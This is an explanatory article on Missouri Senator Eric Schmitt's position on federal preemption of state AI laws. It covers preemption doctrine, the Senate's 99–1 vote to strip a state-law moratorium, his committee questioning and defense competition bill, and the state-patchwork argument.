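# Eric Schmitt's support for federal preemption of state AI laws

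## Who Eric Schmitt is, and what it means to preempt state AI laws

Eric Schmitt, a Republican United States senator from Missouri, has called for federal preemption of state laws on artificial intelligence, meaning that federal law would displace state law on the same subject. (He is not Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google.) Preemption matters for AI because the states have done much of the legislating. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) cites a New York University count of 107 AI laws that 41 states passed in 2024. Most were narrow, such as the bans in 22 states on using AI to make child sexual abuse material or other nonconsensual sexual imagery. An early attempt in Congress to hold the states back failed on July 1, 2025, when the Senate voted 99–1 to strike a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, a reversal that Gundani (2025) calls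 notable for its speed. Schmitt called for preemption that October in Kansas City, according to Startland News.

Schmitt held state office in Missouri before he joined the US Senate in January 2023. Vote Smart, a nonprofit that keeps records on politicians, lists him as a state senator until 2017, state treasurer until 2019 and attorney general until 2023. As attorney general he filed *Missouri v. Biden*, which accused the federal government of colluding with social media companies to censor speech. It is the only case mentioned in the U.S. House of Representatives' one-paragraph *Eric Schmitt Biography* (2023), and he still brings it up when he talks about AI. He sits on the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, which handles many of the chamber's AI bills. The Office of Senator Eric Schmitt also lists seats on Armed Services and on Judiciary, where he chairs the subcommittee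 on the Constitution.

### How federal law displaces state law

The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land," even when state law conflicts with it. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins and Pepper, 2023), a legal primer for Congress, treats the clause as the foundation of preemption doctrine. *An Introduction to Federal Preemption* (2017), by lawyers for the advocacy group Better Balance, describes it as a choice-of-law provision. The clause determines which law prevails when valid federal and state laws conflict, but it doesn't give Congress the power to pass laws.

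So Congress needs some other power before it can preempt. For AI the obvious candidate is the Commerce Clause, which lets Congress regulate trade among the states. A company that trains a model in one state and sells it in the other forty-nine is part of that trade. The White House has argued that states must stay out of regulating at least the development of models, because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon." Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap*, a critique of the White House's March 2026 legislative framework, answers that this allows Congress to regulate AI but doesn't prevent states from doing so. Current law favors the critics, since states already regulate food and trucks, which also cross state lines. Courts do sometimes strike down a state law when no federal statute is involved, but under the usual test they weigh the burden on interstate commerce against the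 local benefits.

When Congress does act, it can preempt state law in two ways. In express preemption, the statute contains a clause identifying the state laws it displaces. For example, when Congress reduced federal regulation of airlines in 1978, it also barred states from making rules on airline "rates, routes, or services." In implied preemption, a court infers from a statute's structure and purpose that Congress meant to displace state law. An earlier edition of the primer, the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019), divides implied preemption into field preemption, where federal rules are so pervasive or the federal interest so dominant that they leave no room for state law, and conflict preemption.

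Conflict preemption applies when no one can obey both the federal and the state law, or when the state law is an obstacle to what Congress wanted. If a federal law forbade employers to feed applicants' race into hiring software, and a state law required them to do so for a bias audit, no employer could obey both and the state law would be preempted. If Congress passed a statute to get medical AI into hospitals quickly, and a state imposed a two-year wait, a hospital could obey both by waiting, but a court might still find that the state law was an obstacle. Obstacle cases are harder to predict because the judge first has to decide what Congress wanted.

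The Supreme Court has allowed courts to look for implied preemption even in a statute that has an express preemption clause. Drafters who want to protect some state laws therefore add a savings clause, which the Duke Sanford School of Public Policy (2022) defines as a provision clarifying that federal law does not preempt certain categories of state law. Much of the argument over federal AI bills is about the wording of these two clauses.

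### Three tools and one Colorado law

People in Washington use "preemption" loosely for three different tools. Colorado's AI Act, passed in 2024, shows how much they differ. According to Fu and Phillips-Robins, the act covers AI systems that companies use to make "consequential" decisions in areas such as housing, employment, health care and education. Developers must document their systems, assess the risk of bias, and take "reasonable" care to protect consumers from discrimination or face liability. Companies that deploy the systems also have duties. The act went further than discrimination law, which ordinarily applies to the employer or landlord after the harm, by putting duties on the software's developer before anyone had used it. Jared Polis, the governor who signed the act, had reservations about how broad it was, and the legislature later postponed its start to June 30, 2026.

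A moratorium would stop Colorado from enforcing the act for a fixed number of years without putting a federal rule in its place. The act would remain law, but developers could skip the bias assessment without penalty until the moratorium ended. The duties would then revive unless Congress had acted again. A moratorium may also be legally vulnerable. According to Fu and Phillips-Robins, the Supreme Court has held that Congress may not bar states from legislating in a field unless it also creates a federal scheme that regulates private actors. A moratorium would also depart from past practice, since Congress typically supplied a federal rule when it preempted state law on earlier technologies, from aircraft to food labels.

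A federal standard replaces state rules with national ones, so its effect on Colorado depends on the drafting, and the 2026 drafts differ a good deal. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would put a duty of care on AI firms and override state AI laws, so developers would owe the federal duty instead of Colorado's. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House draft, is milder. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), it would preempt only state regulation "specifically targeting artificial intelligence model development" for three years, and would leave in place state rules on how people deploy and use AI. Colorado would probably lose some of its developer duties for those three years and keep its rules for employers and landlords who use the systems.

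Both the House draft and the White House framework would also preserve generally applicable laws, such as civil rights statutes, which cover AI along with everything else. A tenant in Denver rejected by a biased screening program could still sue under ordinary discrimination law. But it can be unclear which laws count as generally applicable. Just Security gives the example of a state rule requiring employers to audit their hiring algorithms for bias. The rule rests on an ordinary antidiscrimination principle, but its text is about AI, and the White House framework gives courts no way to choose between the two readings.

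Congress's remaining tool is to offer states funds on the condition that they not enforce certain kinds of AI laws. This relies on its spending power rather than the Supremacy Clause, so it is not strictly preemption. Colorado's act would remain valid, and the state could keep enforcing it by refusing the money, but the condition may have much the same effect as preemption on a state that needs the funds. The proposed source is the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program (BEAD), which holds about $42.5 billion for internet access in the states. S&P Global reported that roughly $21 billion of it remained for purposes other than building networks, which gives Congress considerable leverage. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 took a similar approach. An essay in the Harvard Law Review describes it as encouraging agencies to explore withholding funds from states with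 "onerous" AI rules.

### Schmitt's questions at two hearings

Schmitt had two good occasions in 2025 to raise state AI laws in committee, and he used neither.

On May 8 the Commerce Committee heard from four technology executives, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the committee, opened by praising a 1998 freeze on internet taxes for preventing state laws from hindering e-commerce, and he promised a bill that would "prevent needless state overregulation." Schmitt used his time to discuss Europe and China, according to the official transcript, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025). He asked what specifically had gone wrong with European regulation, and Altman replied that a long process before release delays OpenAI's new models and features in Europe, sometimes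 by months.

Schmitt then returned to Altman's earlier remark that companies will increasingly design chips, models and consumer products together, which economists call vertical integration. Schmitt estimated that China was perhaps two to six months behind the United States on language models and a couple of years behind on chips, and asked whether integration would widen the American lead or help China catch up. Altman did not quite answer. He said that the US advantage lay in products, because a company with millions of daily users learns things that good chips and models alone cannot provide, and he admitted to "talking my book a little bit."

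Schmitt's last question came closest to regulation. He worried that AI might end up policing "misinformation," and he pointed out that voluntary standards from NIST, the federal agency for technical standards, already treated its spread as a risk. He asked how the United States could avoid Europe's course. Intrator complained instead about balkanization, saying that each part of the European Union has its own set of rules, which makes large investments hard. The standard argument against a "patchwork," the usual word for AI rules that differ from state to state, is the same argument applied to states. Schmitt steered him back to speech, saying, "Jurisdictionally I am talking about content now." Five months after this exchange in May, Schmitt made a version of the patchwork argument himself.

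On September 10, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, appeared before a Commerce subcommittee. According to the transcript, the Senate Commerce Committee's *AI've Got a Plan* (2026), Cruz asked whether the administration supported preempting laws like those of California and Colorado. Kratsios called a patchwork "anti-innovation" and said his office was looking closely at preemption. Schmitt instead used his time on source bias, the slant that a language model picks up from its source material. He objected that many popular models rely on Wikipedia to rank how trustworthy news outlets are. He also read out one-word answers that his staff had got from ChatGPT within the past hour, on gender-affirming care for children, masks, the origin of COVID-19 and the existence of God. These answers are weak evidence of bias, since the staff had tried only a handful of prompts and had mostly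 told the model to answer yes or no.

His next question bears more on preemption. He asked for the government's view on "whether it is disclosure requirements or audit standards or something," and mentioned a recent suicide that had followed a conversation with a chatbot. Mandatory disclosure and audits are regulation similar to Colorado's, which, according to Fu and Phillips-Robins, requires assessments that cover political bias along with race and gender. Schmitt asked about such measures but did not propose them. Kratsios answered by describing purchasing policy. He said an executive order on "Woke AI" had told the White House budget office to write guidance so that the government buys only "truth seeking and accurate" models. Schmitt did not press for more. He said the better hope was a market with as many competitors as possible and, citing *Missouri v. Biden*, accused the previous administration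 of trying to lock in monopolies.

### The defense competition bill

Schmitt had already backed legislation on that theme. On May 15, 2025, a week after the Altman hearing, Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the Protecting AI and Cloud Competition in Defense Act with Schmitt as cosponsor. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the two had introduced a similar bill in December 2024, which Congress never enacted.

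The U.S. Senate's *Protecting AI and Cloud Competition in Defense Act of 2025* (2025) would require the Pentagon to hold a competition every time it bought cloud computing, data infrastructure or a foundation model, the kind of large general-purpose model that underlies products like ChatGPT. The government would keep exclusive rights to its own data. The Pentagon would also have to lower barriers for small firms, and to favor systems that let data and programs move among several cloud providers, unless that proved infeasible or dangerous to national security.

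Under a separate part of the bill, the Pentagon would rewrite its purchasing rules to bar large contractors from using government data to train or improve their commercial products without express authorization. The rule would cover companies with at least $50 million in Defense Department contracts in any of the previous five fiscal years. A company that broke it could face fines or lose its contract, though senior acquisition officials could grant exemptions for national security. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would report to Congress on competition and concentration in the AI market by January 15, 2027, and then annually for four years, with a public version each time. Schmitt's press release, *Senator Schmitt Renews Bipartisan Push to Support AI, Cloud Computing Innovation*, differs on two points from the bill's text, which would be the binding version. In the release, the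 report appears every four years, and the $50 million threshold also applies to the competition rules.

In the same release, Schmitt objected to "allowing a select group of companies to dominate the awards process." Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Warren, Schmitt Renew Bipartisan Fight for More Competition* (2025) more bluntly presents the bill as a way to rein in "Big Tech monopolies." The bill was still in the Armed Services Committee in June 2026, according to the tracking site PolicySoup. Schmitt also joined Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, on the U.S. Senate's *S. 1290* (2025), which would have NIST draw up a framework for the AI workforce.

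Schmitt therefore does not oppose federal AI rules in principle. His office promised "meaningful regulation" in *Senator Schmitt and Senator Warren Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Encourage Resiliency, Competition* (2024). But the rules in the defense bill bind only the Pentagon and the companies that choose to sell to it. They put no duty on a firm that sells tenant-screening software to a landlord in Denver, and the bill contains no clause preempting state law. A senator could vote for it and want a strict federal standard for the private market, a light one, or none.

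## The ten-year moratorium and the Senate's 99–1 vote to remove it

In the early hours of July 1, 2025, Schmitt and 98 other senators voted to remove a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws from the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's tax and spending package. Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main sponsor, also voted to remove it. Three months later, Schmitt was calling for federal preemption. Whether this was a reversal depends on what the moratorium would have done and how much choice senators still had when they voted.

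### From a flat ban to a condition on broadband money

Congress considered three main versions.

| Version | What states could not do | How long | Exemptions | What a state stood to lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House, passed May 22 | Enforce laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems | Ten years | Criminal penalties; laws that do not single out AI | The power to enforce, whether or not it took federal money |
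| Senate, released June 5 | The same, if they took BEAD money | Ten years | Much the same | BEAD money, though senators disputed how much |
| Cruz–Blackburn amendment, June 30 | The same, if they took a share of a new $500 million | Five years | Laws that ease AI's adoption; generally applicable laws that put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI | A share of the $500 million, and perhaps other BEAD grants |

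The House passed the larger bill 215–214, with its version of the moratorium as a small part. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Republicans added the exemption for criminal penalties late, after talks with consumer protection groups, so that states could keep prosecuting people over AI-made child sexual abuse material. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican and one of the moratorium's main proponents, said states could still use their fraud and deception laws against AI companies, provided those laws did not target AI specifically.

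Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, doubted that many legislatures would pass new AI laws they couldn't enforce. Cantwell's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* lists existing laws that would have gone unenforced, including Colorado's AI Act, the parts of 17 states' privacy laws that let people opt out of automated profiling, and Maryland's rules on which AI systems its agencies may buy. The moratorium exempted criminal penalties but not civil remedies, so it would have blocked, for example, the lawsuits Montana lets candidates bring over deceptive deepfakes shortly before an election. Cantwell was arguing against the moratorium, and she marks some of her examples as only possible, including Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects singers against imitations of their voices. None of the examples comes from Missouri, so Schmitt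 may have had fewer home-state laws to defend than Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican, did.

The House text ran into trouble in the Senate because it was part of a reconciliation bill. Such a bill needs only a simple majority, while most others need 60 votes to get past a filibuster, and the moratorium could not get 60 votes with Democrats opposed. But reconciliation bills must follow the Byrd Rule, which restricts the Senate from including provisions that are mainly about something other than the budget, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington. A flat ban on enforcing state laws looks like such a provision. Obernolte insisted that the House had drafted its text to be "Byrd compatible," according to NOTUS's *Hawley Says He'll 'Do Everything I Can to Kill' the AI Provision*. Cruz told the same outlet that the ban was "sound policy" but might not survive the rule.

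Cruz's solution was to attach the ban to federal spending. Under the Senate text of June 5, a state that wanted BEAD money would have to stop enforcing its AI laws for ten years. Because the provision now helped determine who received federal funds, it was arguably budgetary. Its sponsors also renamed it a "temporary pause." KSL's *Some Utah GOP lawmakers push back against federal pause on AI laws* reported that the Senate parliamentarian, who advises the chamber on its rules, accepted the new version, which surprised some lawmakers. KSL expected it to have much the same effect as the House ban. That would be true only if states couldn't afford to refuse the money, so the amount mattered a great deal.

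### Was it $500 million or $42.5 billion?

Read narrowly, the condition covered only $500 million in new money. Cantwell said a loophole exposed the entire BEAD program, about $42.5 billion, and that the provision held the funds "hostage." The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that the parliamentarian was still reviewing the matter on June 27. It also noted that Texas, Cruz's home state, had just enacted a sweeping AI law that would probably have put the state's money at risk.

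The text of the five-year amendment, which the Congressional Record (2025) prints in full, supports part of each side's case. It appropriates $500 million, available until September 2030, including $25 million for negotiating bulk discounts on AI infrastructure. No state may receive any of the new money while it enforces the AI laws the amendment covers, and the pause binds only states that have received some of that money. As written, a state that turned down its share would therefore keep both its AI laws and its existing broadband grants.

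The loophole is in a clause that would let the Commerce Department official who runs BEAD withdraw "grant funds awarded" to a state that had accepted some of the new money and then broken the pause. The clause doesn't limit the withdrawal to the new money. An even split among the fifty states would give each $9.5 million of the remaining $475 million and $850 million of the whole program, though the real shares vary widely. A state that accepted the $9.5 million and later enforced a law on chatbots could therefore have put about ninety times as much at risk.

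Cantwell also argued that states might not be able to refuse the new money. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect*, she said Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, could distribute the $500 million by formula instead of waiting for states to apply, then reject a state's broadband plan unless it included the new money. The amendment doesn't order him to do this, so her argument depends on a prediction about how he would use his powers. She had some grounds for this prediction because he had already revoked approvals for BEAD spending on anything other than building networks. Still, the risk to the full $42.5 billion was much clearer for states that took the new money than for states that declined it.

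### The objectors and the five-year deal

Republicans held 53 Senate seats, so four of them were enough for a majority to strike the moratorium if all 47 members on the Democratic side voted to do so. The Texas Tribune named Blackburn, Josh Hawley of Missouri, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin as the most ardent Republican opponents. Susan Collins of Maine later joined the amendment to strike. The rest of the bill could survive at most three Republican defections, with the vice president breaking the tie, so party leaders had little reason to lose a vote over AI.

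Much of the pressure came from Republicans outside Washington. Opponents included 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general and legislators from all 50 states, according to Inside Privacy. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Trump's former press secretary, led the governors, according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) reported that Republican dissenters worried about deepfakes, jobs and states' rights.

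At a hearing in May, Blackburn said that Congress could not call for a moratorium "until we pass something that is federally preemptive." She accepted that federal law might one day displace Tennessee's, but she wanted to see the federal law first. That left room for a deal, and over the last weekend of June she and Cruz agreed to cut the pause to five years and add exemptions meant to cover the laws she cared about.

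The exemptions were narrower than they sounded. States could still enforce laws whose main purpose and effect was to clear the way for AI, such as by speeding up permits. A law that put requirements on AI systems generally survived only if federal law imposed the requirement or if the state law was "generally applicable." The amendment listed examples of what a generally applicable law might cover, including child online safety, child sexual abuse material and protection of a person's voice or likeness. But such a law also had to deal with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden." The text also dropped the House's separate exemption for criminal penalties.

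One of Cantwell's examples was a New York proposal that would require chatbot companies to provide a suicide hotline number when self-harm comes up. Because this safety rule would apply only to chatbots, a company could argue that it isn't generally applicable. If a court disagreed, the company could still argue that the burden was undue. EPIC (2025), a privacy advocacy group, made a similar point about the ELVIS Act and laws on child sexual abuse material, arguing that a law protecting people from AI will often necessarily burden AI. Cantwell's claim that the amendment would also wipe out decades-old robocall laws is harder to accept, because it depends on treating a simple automatic dialer as artificial intelligence. She also said states and parents would have to prove that a law imposed no undue burden, but the amendment's text doesn't assign the burden of proof.

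The deal lasted about a day. According to *Senators Reject 10-Year Ban on State-Level AI Regulation* (Perrigo and Chow, 2025), 140 mostly left-leaning groups wrote that the vague standards would let technology companies challenge nearly any state law in court. Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, said he had called Blackburn to urge her to strike the provision. Blackburn pulled out on the night of June 30, saying the language could still let technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives."

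### The vote at 4 a.m.

By then the Senate was well into a vote-a-rama, the long run of amendment votes before a reconciliation bill passes. According to the Senate Daily Press Gallery (2025), Cruz rose to speak about AI at 4:04 a.m. He said that Trump had called the five-year agreement "terrific" and that it would have passed easily if the other side had not backed out. He blamed China, Gavin Newsom, a teachers' union leader and "transgender groups," among others, but left out the Republican governors.

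Cruz then withdrew the five-year amendment. The ten-year text was still in the bill, and he suggested that the Senate use a voice vote to adopt Blackburn's amendment striking it, which would have left no record of how each senator voted. He said many colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter." Blackburn replied that Congress had failed to legislate on new technology while the states had acted. She asked for a recorded vote, which is why Schmitt's individual vote is on record.

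Voting opened at 4:09, and the result came at 4:24. The roll call on GovInfo, the government's document site, lists Schmitt, Hawley and Cruz among the 99 yeas. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted no, and Perrigo and Chow quote someone with knowledge of the matter who thought Tillis might have done it by mistake. The Senate passed the rest of the bill 51–50 around noon, and Trump signed it on July 4.

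### Reading Schmitt's vote

Before Schmitt voted, Cruz, the moratorium's sponsor, had withdrawn the compromise and told colleagues to strike what remained. Voting no would have meant defending the ten-year version against Cruz's advice, with no prospect of saving it. Both supporters and opponents of preemption therefore had reason to vote yes, and many of each did. Mike Rounds of South Dakota had told NOTUS in May, "I support the concept," because AI is interstate commerce, and he voted to strike. So did John Thune, the majority leader, who had called for "a light touch" on AI a few days earlier, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Shoots Down 10-Year Ban on State AI Regulations*. Schmitt's yes vote is almost no evidence about whether he wanted state AI laws to stand.

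The vote does show that Schmitt was unwilling to go on record for the ten-year text once it had lost, though even that may not mean much. About an hour earlier, he had voted for an amendment to end wind and solar tax credits, which failed 21–79, so he was willing to lose that night when he cared about the policy. But Cruz, who certainly cared about the moratorium, voted the same way both times.

We also can't tell from the roll call how Schmitt would have voted on the five-year deal, because Cruz withdrew it before the vote. Nor can we tell whether Schmitt supported a federal standard, because the moratorium didn't include one. A senator could reject the moratorium for that reason and still want Congress to preempt the states with a law of its own. Blackburn said as much, and Cantwell, who opposed the moratorium throughout, welcomed the result as a chance to write "a new federal framework"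 (Gross, 2025, *Senate votes 99-1 to remove AI moratorium from megabill*).

No public statement by Schmitt on the moratorium has surfaced in national coverage from May to July 2025, although one may exist in a Missouri newspaper or a social media post. The press gallery's log for the night of the vote records him speaking once, on Medicaid. At the Commerce Committee hearing on May 8, five days before a House committee approved the moratorium, Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming, not Schmitt, asked Sam Altman how a patchwork of state rules would affect American competitiveness (Lima-Strong, *Transcript*, 2025).

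Hawley, Missouri's other senator, explained his opposition publicly. In May he told NOTUS, "I'll try to do everything I can to kill that." He asked why a party of individual rights would stop states from protecting people's personal information and artists' work. He offered to work with Democrats to remove the provision, and on June 25 he joined Blackburn and Paul in a letter asking Thune to drop it, according to PYMNTS (2025). He called the provision a giveaway to "some of the worst corporate actors out there." Schmitt voted the same way as Hawley, but his reasons are not known. He had also complained about dominant technology companies, in his defense bill with Elizabeth Warren, but there is no sign that he applied the complaint to the moratorium.

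Supporters of preemption kept pursuing it after the 99–1 vote. Cruz had said in May that he would file a separate bill if the provision was removed from the budget package. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, promised after the vote to keep working toward "state preemption in the end." Advocates opposed to preemption also expected standalone bills, according to Axios' *New push for national AI rules likely after state ban fails*. By the time Republicans tried again, through the annual defense bill in late 2025, Schmitt had taken a public position.

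## Schmitt's argument against separate rules in each state

Schmitt made his clearest statement on preemption on October 14, 2025, at a technology roundtable in Kansas City, which straddles the Missouri-Kansas border. Kara Lowe, chief executive of the host, the KC Tech Council, complained of "an ever-complex patchwork" of state policies. Schmitt agreed and said it was "probably important for the federal government to come in and preempt this." He asked the audience to imagine Kansas with one set of AI rules and Missouri with another. "That's not going to work," he said. Wilmore (2025) reported the exchange in *Missouri's weapon in the AI race with China* for Startland News, a Kansas City outlet.

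In the remarks Wilmore quotes, Schmitt names no state law he wants to displace and gives no content for the federal rule. But he also talked that day about small companies and China, and together his comments and Lowe's make a fuller argument, though neither of them set it out in this order:

1. AI products cross state lines. Schmitt took this for granted when he compared Kansas with Missouri.
2. Differing state rules cost small firms more than large ones. This was Lowe's point. She said the "encumbrance" was greater on small and mid-sized companies than on some large ones with big compliance teams.
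3. Small firms supply innovation that the United States needs to beat China. This was Schmitt's. He wanted to keep big technology companies from shutting out "smaller tech or little tech," and said such competition would win the AI race.
4. So one federal rule should apply. This was Schmitt's conclusion, with a "probably" in it.

Michael Kratsios of the White House had already made Lowe's point at the Commerce hearing in September, when he said that a patchwork of state laws gives more power to large companies with "armies of lawyers," according to the Senate Commerce Committee transcript. Schmitt's call that day for more competitors and his defense competition bill suggest that he accepts Lowe's claim about small firms, though he did not make it himself.

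### A small firm on the state line

Suppose a ten-person company in Kansas City, Missouri, sells a chatbot that answers employees' questions about their health benefits. Employers in Missouri and Kansas buy it. How much preemption would help the company depends on how the two states' rules differ. The rules below are hypothetical.

Say Missouri requires the company to keep every conversation for two years, so that investigators can look into complaints, while Kansas requires it to delete every conversation within thirty days. The company could store Missouri conversations and delete Kansas ones, as long as it could tell them apart. But a nurse who lives in Overland Park, Kansas, and works at a hospital in Missouri might come under both laws, and the company would then have to turn her away or break one of them. A federal rule on keeping records would solve the problem. Without one, one of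 the states would have to drop its requirement or write an exception.

State laws probably conflict directly like that less often than they impose separate requirements. Missouri might require a notice at the start of each conversation, and Kansas an annual written risk assessment. The company can do both, but it has to pay for both and keep up with two legislatures' amendments. A federal standard would help here too, but how much depends on its content. If Congress required both the notice and the assessment, the company would save only on legal research. If Congress required only the notice, the company would also save the cost of the assessment, and Kansans would lose whatever protection the assessment gave them.

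Finally, suppose both states require a notice, Kansas once per conversation and Missouri every hour. The company can build the hourly notice and sell one product everywhere, so the difference between the two states costs it very little. Its expense comes from Missouri's strictness, and preemption would lower that expense only if Congress chose a weaker rule than Missouri's. Whether Congress should do that is a separate question from whether the rules should be uniform.

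Companies may often be able to satisfy every state by following one strict rule. Fortune's *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that California, New York and Illinois are more likely to set a de facto national standard than the fifty states are to produce a patchwork. If so, Lowe's worry about compliance costs loses some of its force, but supporters of preemption could instead object that a Missouri company would be following rules written by legislators whom no Missourian elected. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, came close to this objection in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, when he told Congress that some states are far more aggressive and influential on national markets than others. His main example was California. Schmitt's example, with two neighboring states of modest size, doesn't raise this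 problem.

### How much do differing rules cost?

The Kansas City roundtable met at the headquarters of H&R Block, which prepares tax returns under both Kansas and Missouri law. Businesses in the area already deal with two income taxes and two sets of contract, negligence and consumer protection law. Much of that law covers AI. At the September hearing, Ted Cruz said judges were regularly applying consumer protection, negligence and copyright law to cases involving AI. Of those three, only copyright is mainly federal. If a federal AI rule preserved generally applicable laws, the chatbot company would therefore still face many differences between Kansas and Missouri.

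Supporters of preemption can fairly reply that companies know these older laws well and that most of them matter only after someone complains of harm. An AI statute like Colorado's adds work before anyone uses the product. But this reply narrows their argument to the extra work that AI-specific laws create. If firms can cope with two versions of negligence law, a difference between states isn't a serious problem in itself.

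The number of state bills is a poor measure of that cost. Thierer cited more than 1,000 AI-related bills pending across the country, almost 50 of them in California. Most bills never pass, and a company loses only the time it spent following the ones that fail. In Missouri, an AI liability bill had stalled in the state Senate by April 2026, according to the St. Joseph Post (2026). Most of the AI laws that states enacted in 2024 were narrow. A ban on AI-made child sexual abuse material, for example, adds no requirements for a benefits chatbot. Some state programs make things easier for companies. Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Delaware Democrat, told Kratsios that her state had launched an AI "sandbox" that summer, where businesses could test new technologies.

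Still, a company has to watch pending bills because some of them will pass, and one broad law in a large state can cost it more than a hundred narrow ones elsewhere. A better measure would count the laws that set requirements for a particular product in the states where the company sells it. That number could be quite small for the chatbot company, which sells only in Kansas and Missouri, and would be larger for a similar company that sells nationwide.

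Lowe's reasoning about small firms is sound, because a fixed cost takes a larger share of a small firm's revenue. Suppose complying with a second state's rule takes $40,000 of legal and engineering time, whatever the company's size. That is 2 percent of revenue for a firm that takes in $2 million a year, and 0.002 percent for one that takes in $2 billion. Neither Lowe nor Kratsios gave a dollar figure for the burden, though. Lowe speaks for companies that would pay it, so she is well placed to hear about the problem but also has an interest in stressing it.

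The argument also depends on lawmakers treating companies of every size alike, and often they don't. Colorado's act, as passed, exempted many businesses with fewer than 50 employees from its risk-management and assessment duties when they use AI systems. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The chatbot company would be far below that threshold. A federal rule without such thresholds could cost small firms more than the state laws it replaced.

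NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, gave a more concrete account of compliance work when it opposed a Missouri bill, SB 1012. Part of the bill was to take effect on August 28, 2026. The group said companies could not restructure their systems, retrain staff and obtain insurance by then, and it predicted that they would either break the law or withdraw AI services from Missouri. NetChoice was lobbying and probably overstated the danger. It also wrongly said that California's consumer privacy act gave companies six months to comply. California passed that law in June 2018, and it took effect in January 2020. More importantly, the complaint is about a deadline, which Missouri could fix by choosing a later date. Congress could make the same mistake in a federal law.

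NetChoice's opposition also complicates the idea that preemption would help little tech against big tech. If a patchwork of state laws protected large companies, their trade groups would have less reason to fight state bills. Large companies may pay more in total to comply even if small ones pay more in proportion to their size, so both want to avoid the cost. The Dispatch reported similar concerns from the Business Software Alliance, whose members include OpenAI and Oracle. Preemption could well lower costs for both the chatbot company and OpenAI. Whether the smaller company became more competitive would depend on what the federal rule required of each.

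### Little tech and the race with China

The weakest part of Schmitt's argument is the link between small firms and competition with China. In May 2025, Sam Altman told Schmitt that the American advantage lay in products with millions of daily users, which describes OpenAI much better than a ten-person company in Kansas City. Small firms may matter more for spreading AI through the rest of the economy, which is also part of the competition. At the September hearing, Ted Budd of North Carolina said China wanted to direct state money to favored firms that would embed AI in manufacturing, agriculture and services. A hospital that wants a benefits chatbot may well buy it from a small company, so Schmitt's claim is more plausible for this kind of work than for training the most advanced models.

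Even then, someone has to show that state laws are holding these firms back. Schmitt himself estimated in May that China still trailed the United States on both language models and chips. That makes it hard to argue that the country had already lost its lead because of the patchwork, though it doesn't prove the existing state laws were harmless, since Colorado's had not yet taken effect. In Kansas City, Schmitt also stressed domestic computing capacity and energy, and said that American energy needs would be "astronomically higher" within five to ten years. Preempting a state's chatbot rules wouldn't meet those needs, for which he proposed small modular nuclear reactors.

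His allies connect China and preemption in other ways. Thierer said that if the United States let costly state policies develop, it would be like shooting itself in the foot as the race begins. The Dispatch quoted Vice President JD Vance asking whether China would pause if the United States did, but most state AI laws require far less than a pause. For example, a company that has to put a notice on its chatbot can still develop the next one.

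Todd Young of Indiana asked Kratsios about fragmented rules. Kratsios said the United States needed globally prominent standards because China wanted to set up a body in Shanghai to write AI rules for the world, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Budd, Commerce Committee Colleagues Highlight Need to Bolster U.S. leadership*. A country with a single set of rules may find it easier to persuade others to adopt its standards. This supports having a good American standard, but it doesn't support a moratorium that would leave the country without one.

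Competition with China is a reason to avoid slow or expensive rules, whoever writes them, and a strict federal standard could be uniform and still be slow. Some rules also don't hold companies back. Richards, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, told the House Judiciary Committee that law supports innovation by stabilizing markets and giving consumers the trust they need to adopt a new technology. An employer might be more willing to buy the benefits chatbot if the law said who was responsible for its mistakes. Richards and Schmitt could both be right about different rules, so the content of a federal law matters more than its uniformity for this part of the argument.

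### Should the states go first?

Josh Hawley, Schmitt's fellow Missouri Republican, wanted states to remain free to regulate AI. When Republicans tried to put preemption into the annual defense bill in late 2025, Hawley called it a bad idea in an interview, according to The Washington Stand, the news site of the conservative Family Research Council. State lawmakers also wrote to Congress to oppose the effort. They described states as "laboratories of democracy, directly accountable to their residents," and suggested that state and local governments may respond to AI faster than Congress or federal agencies can.

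The laboratory argument is strongest when nobody yet knows which rules work. Richards applied it to AI, saying that the technology's harms and benefits are still uncertain and that preemption now would be reckless. If Missouri required an hourly notice on chatbots and Kansas required none, researchers could compare the results, and other states could decide whether to copy Missouri's rule. Mike Rounds of South Dakota hoped for something similar, telling reporters that Congress might take some of the states' ideas and "incorporate them into a national policy," according to Roll Call's *Trump pledges executive action to counter state AI laws* (2025).

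A supporter of preemption could answer that the effects of a state's AI experiment don't stay inside that state. If the chatbot company shows the hourly notice in both states to save money, Kansans get Missouri's rule without having voted for it, and the researchers lose their comparison. This weakens the argument for experiments, but mostly for rules about how companies build a product. A rule on how a Missouri landlord or hospital may use AI has much less effect in Kansas, so states can test such rules without deciding for their neighbors.

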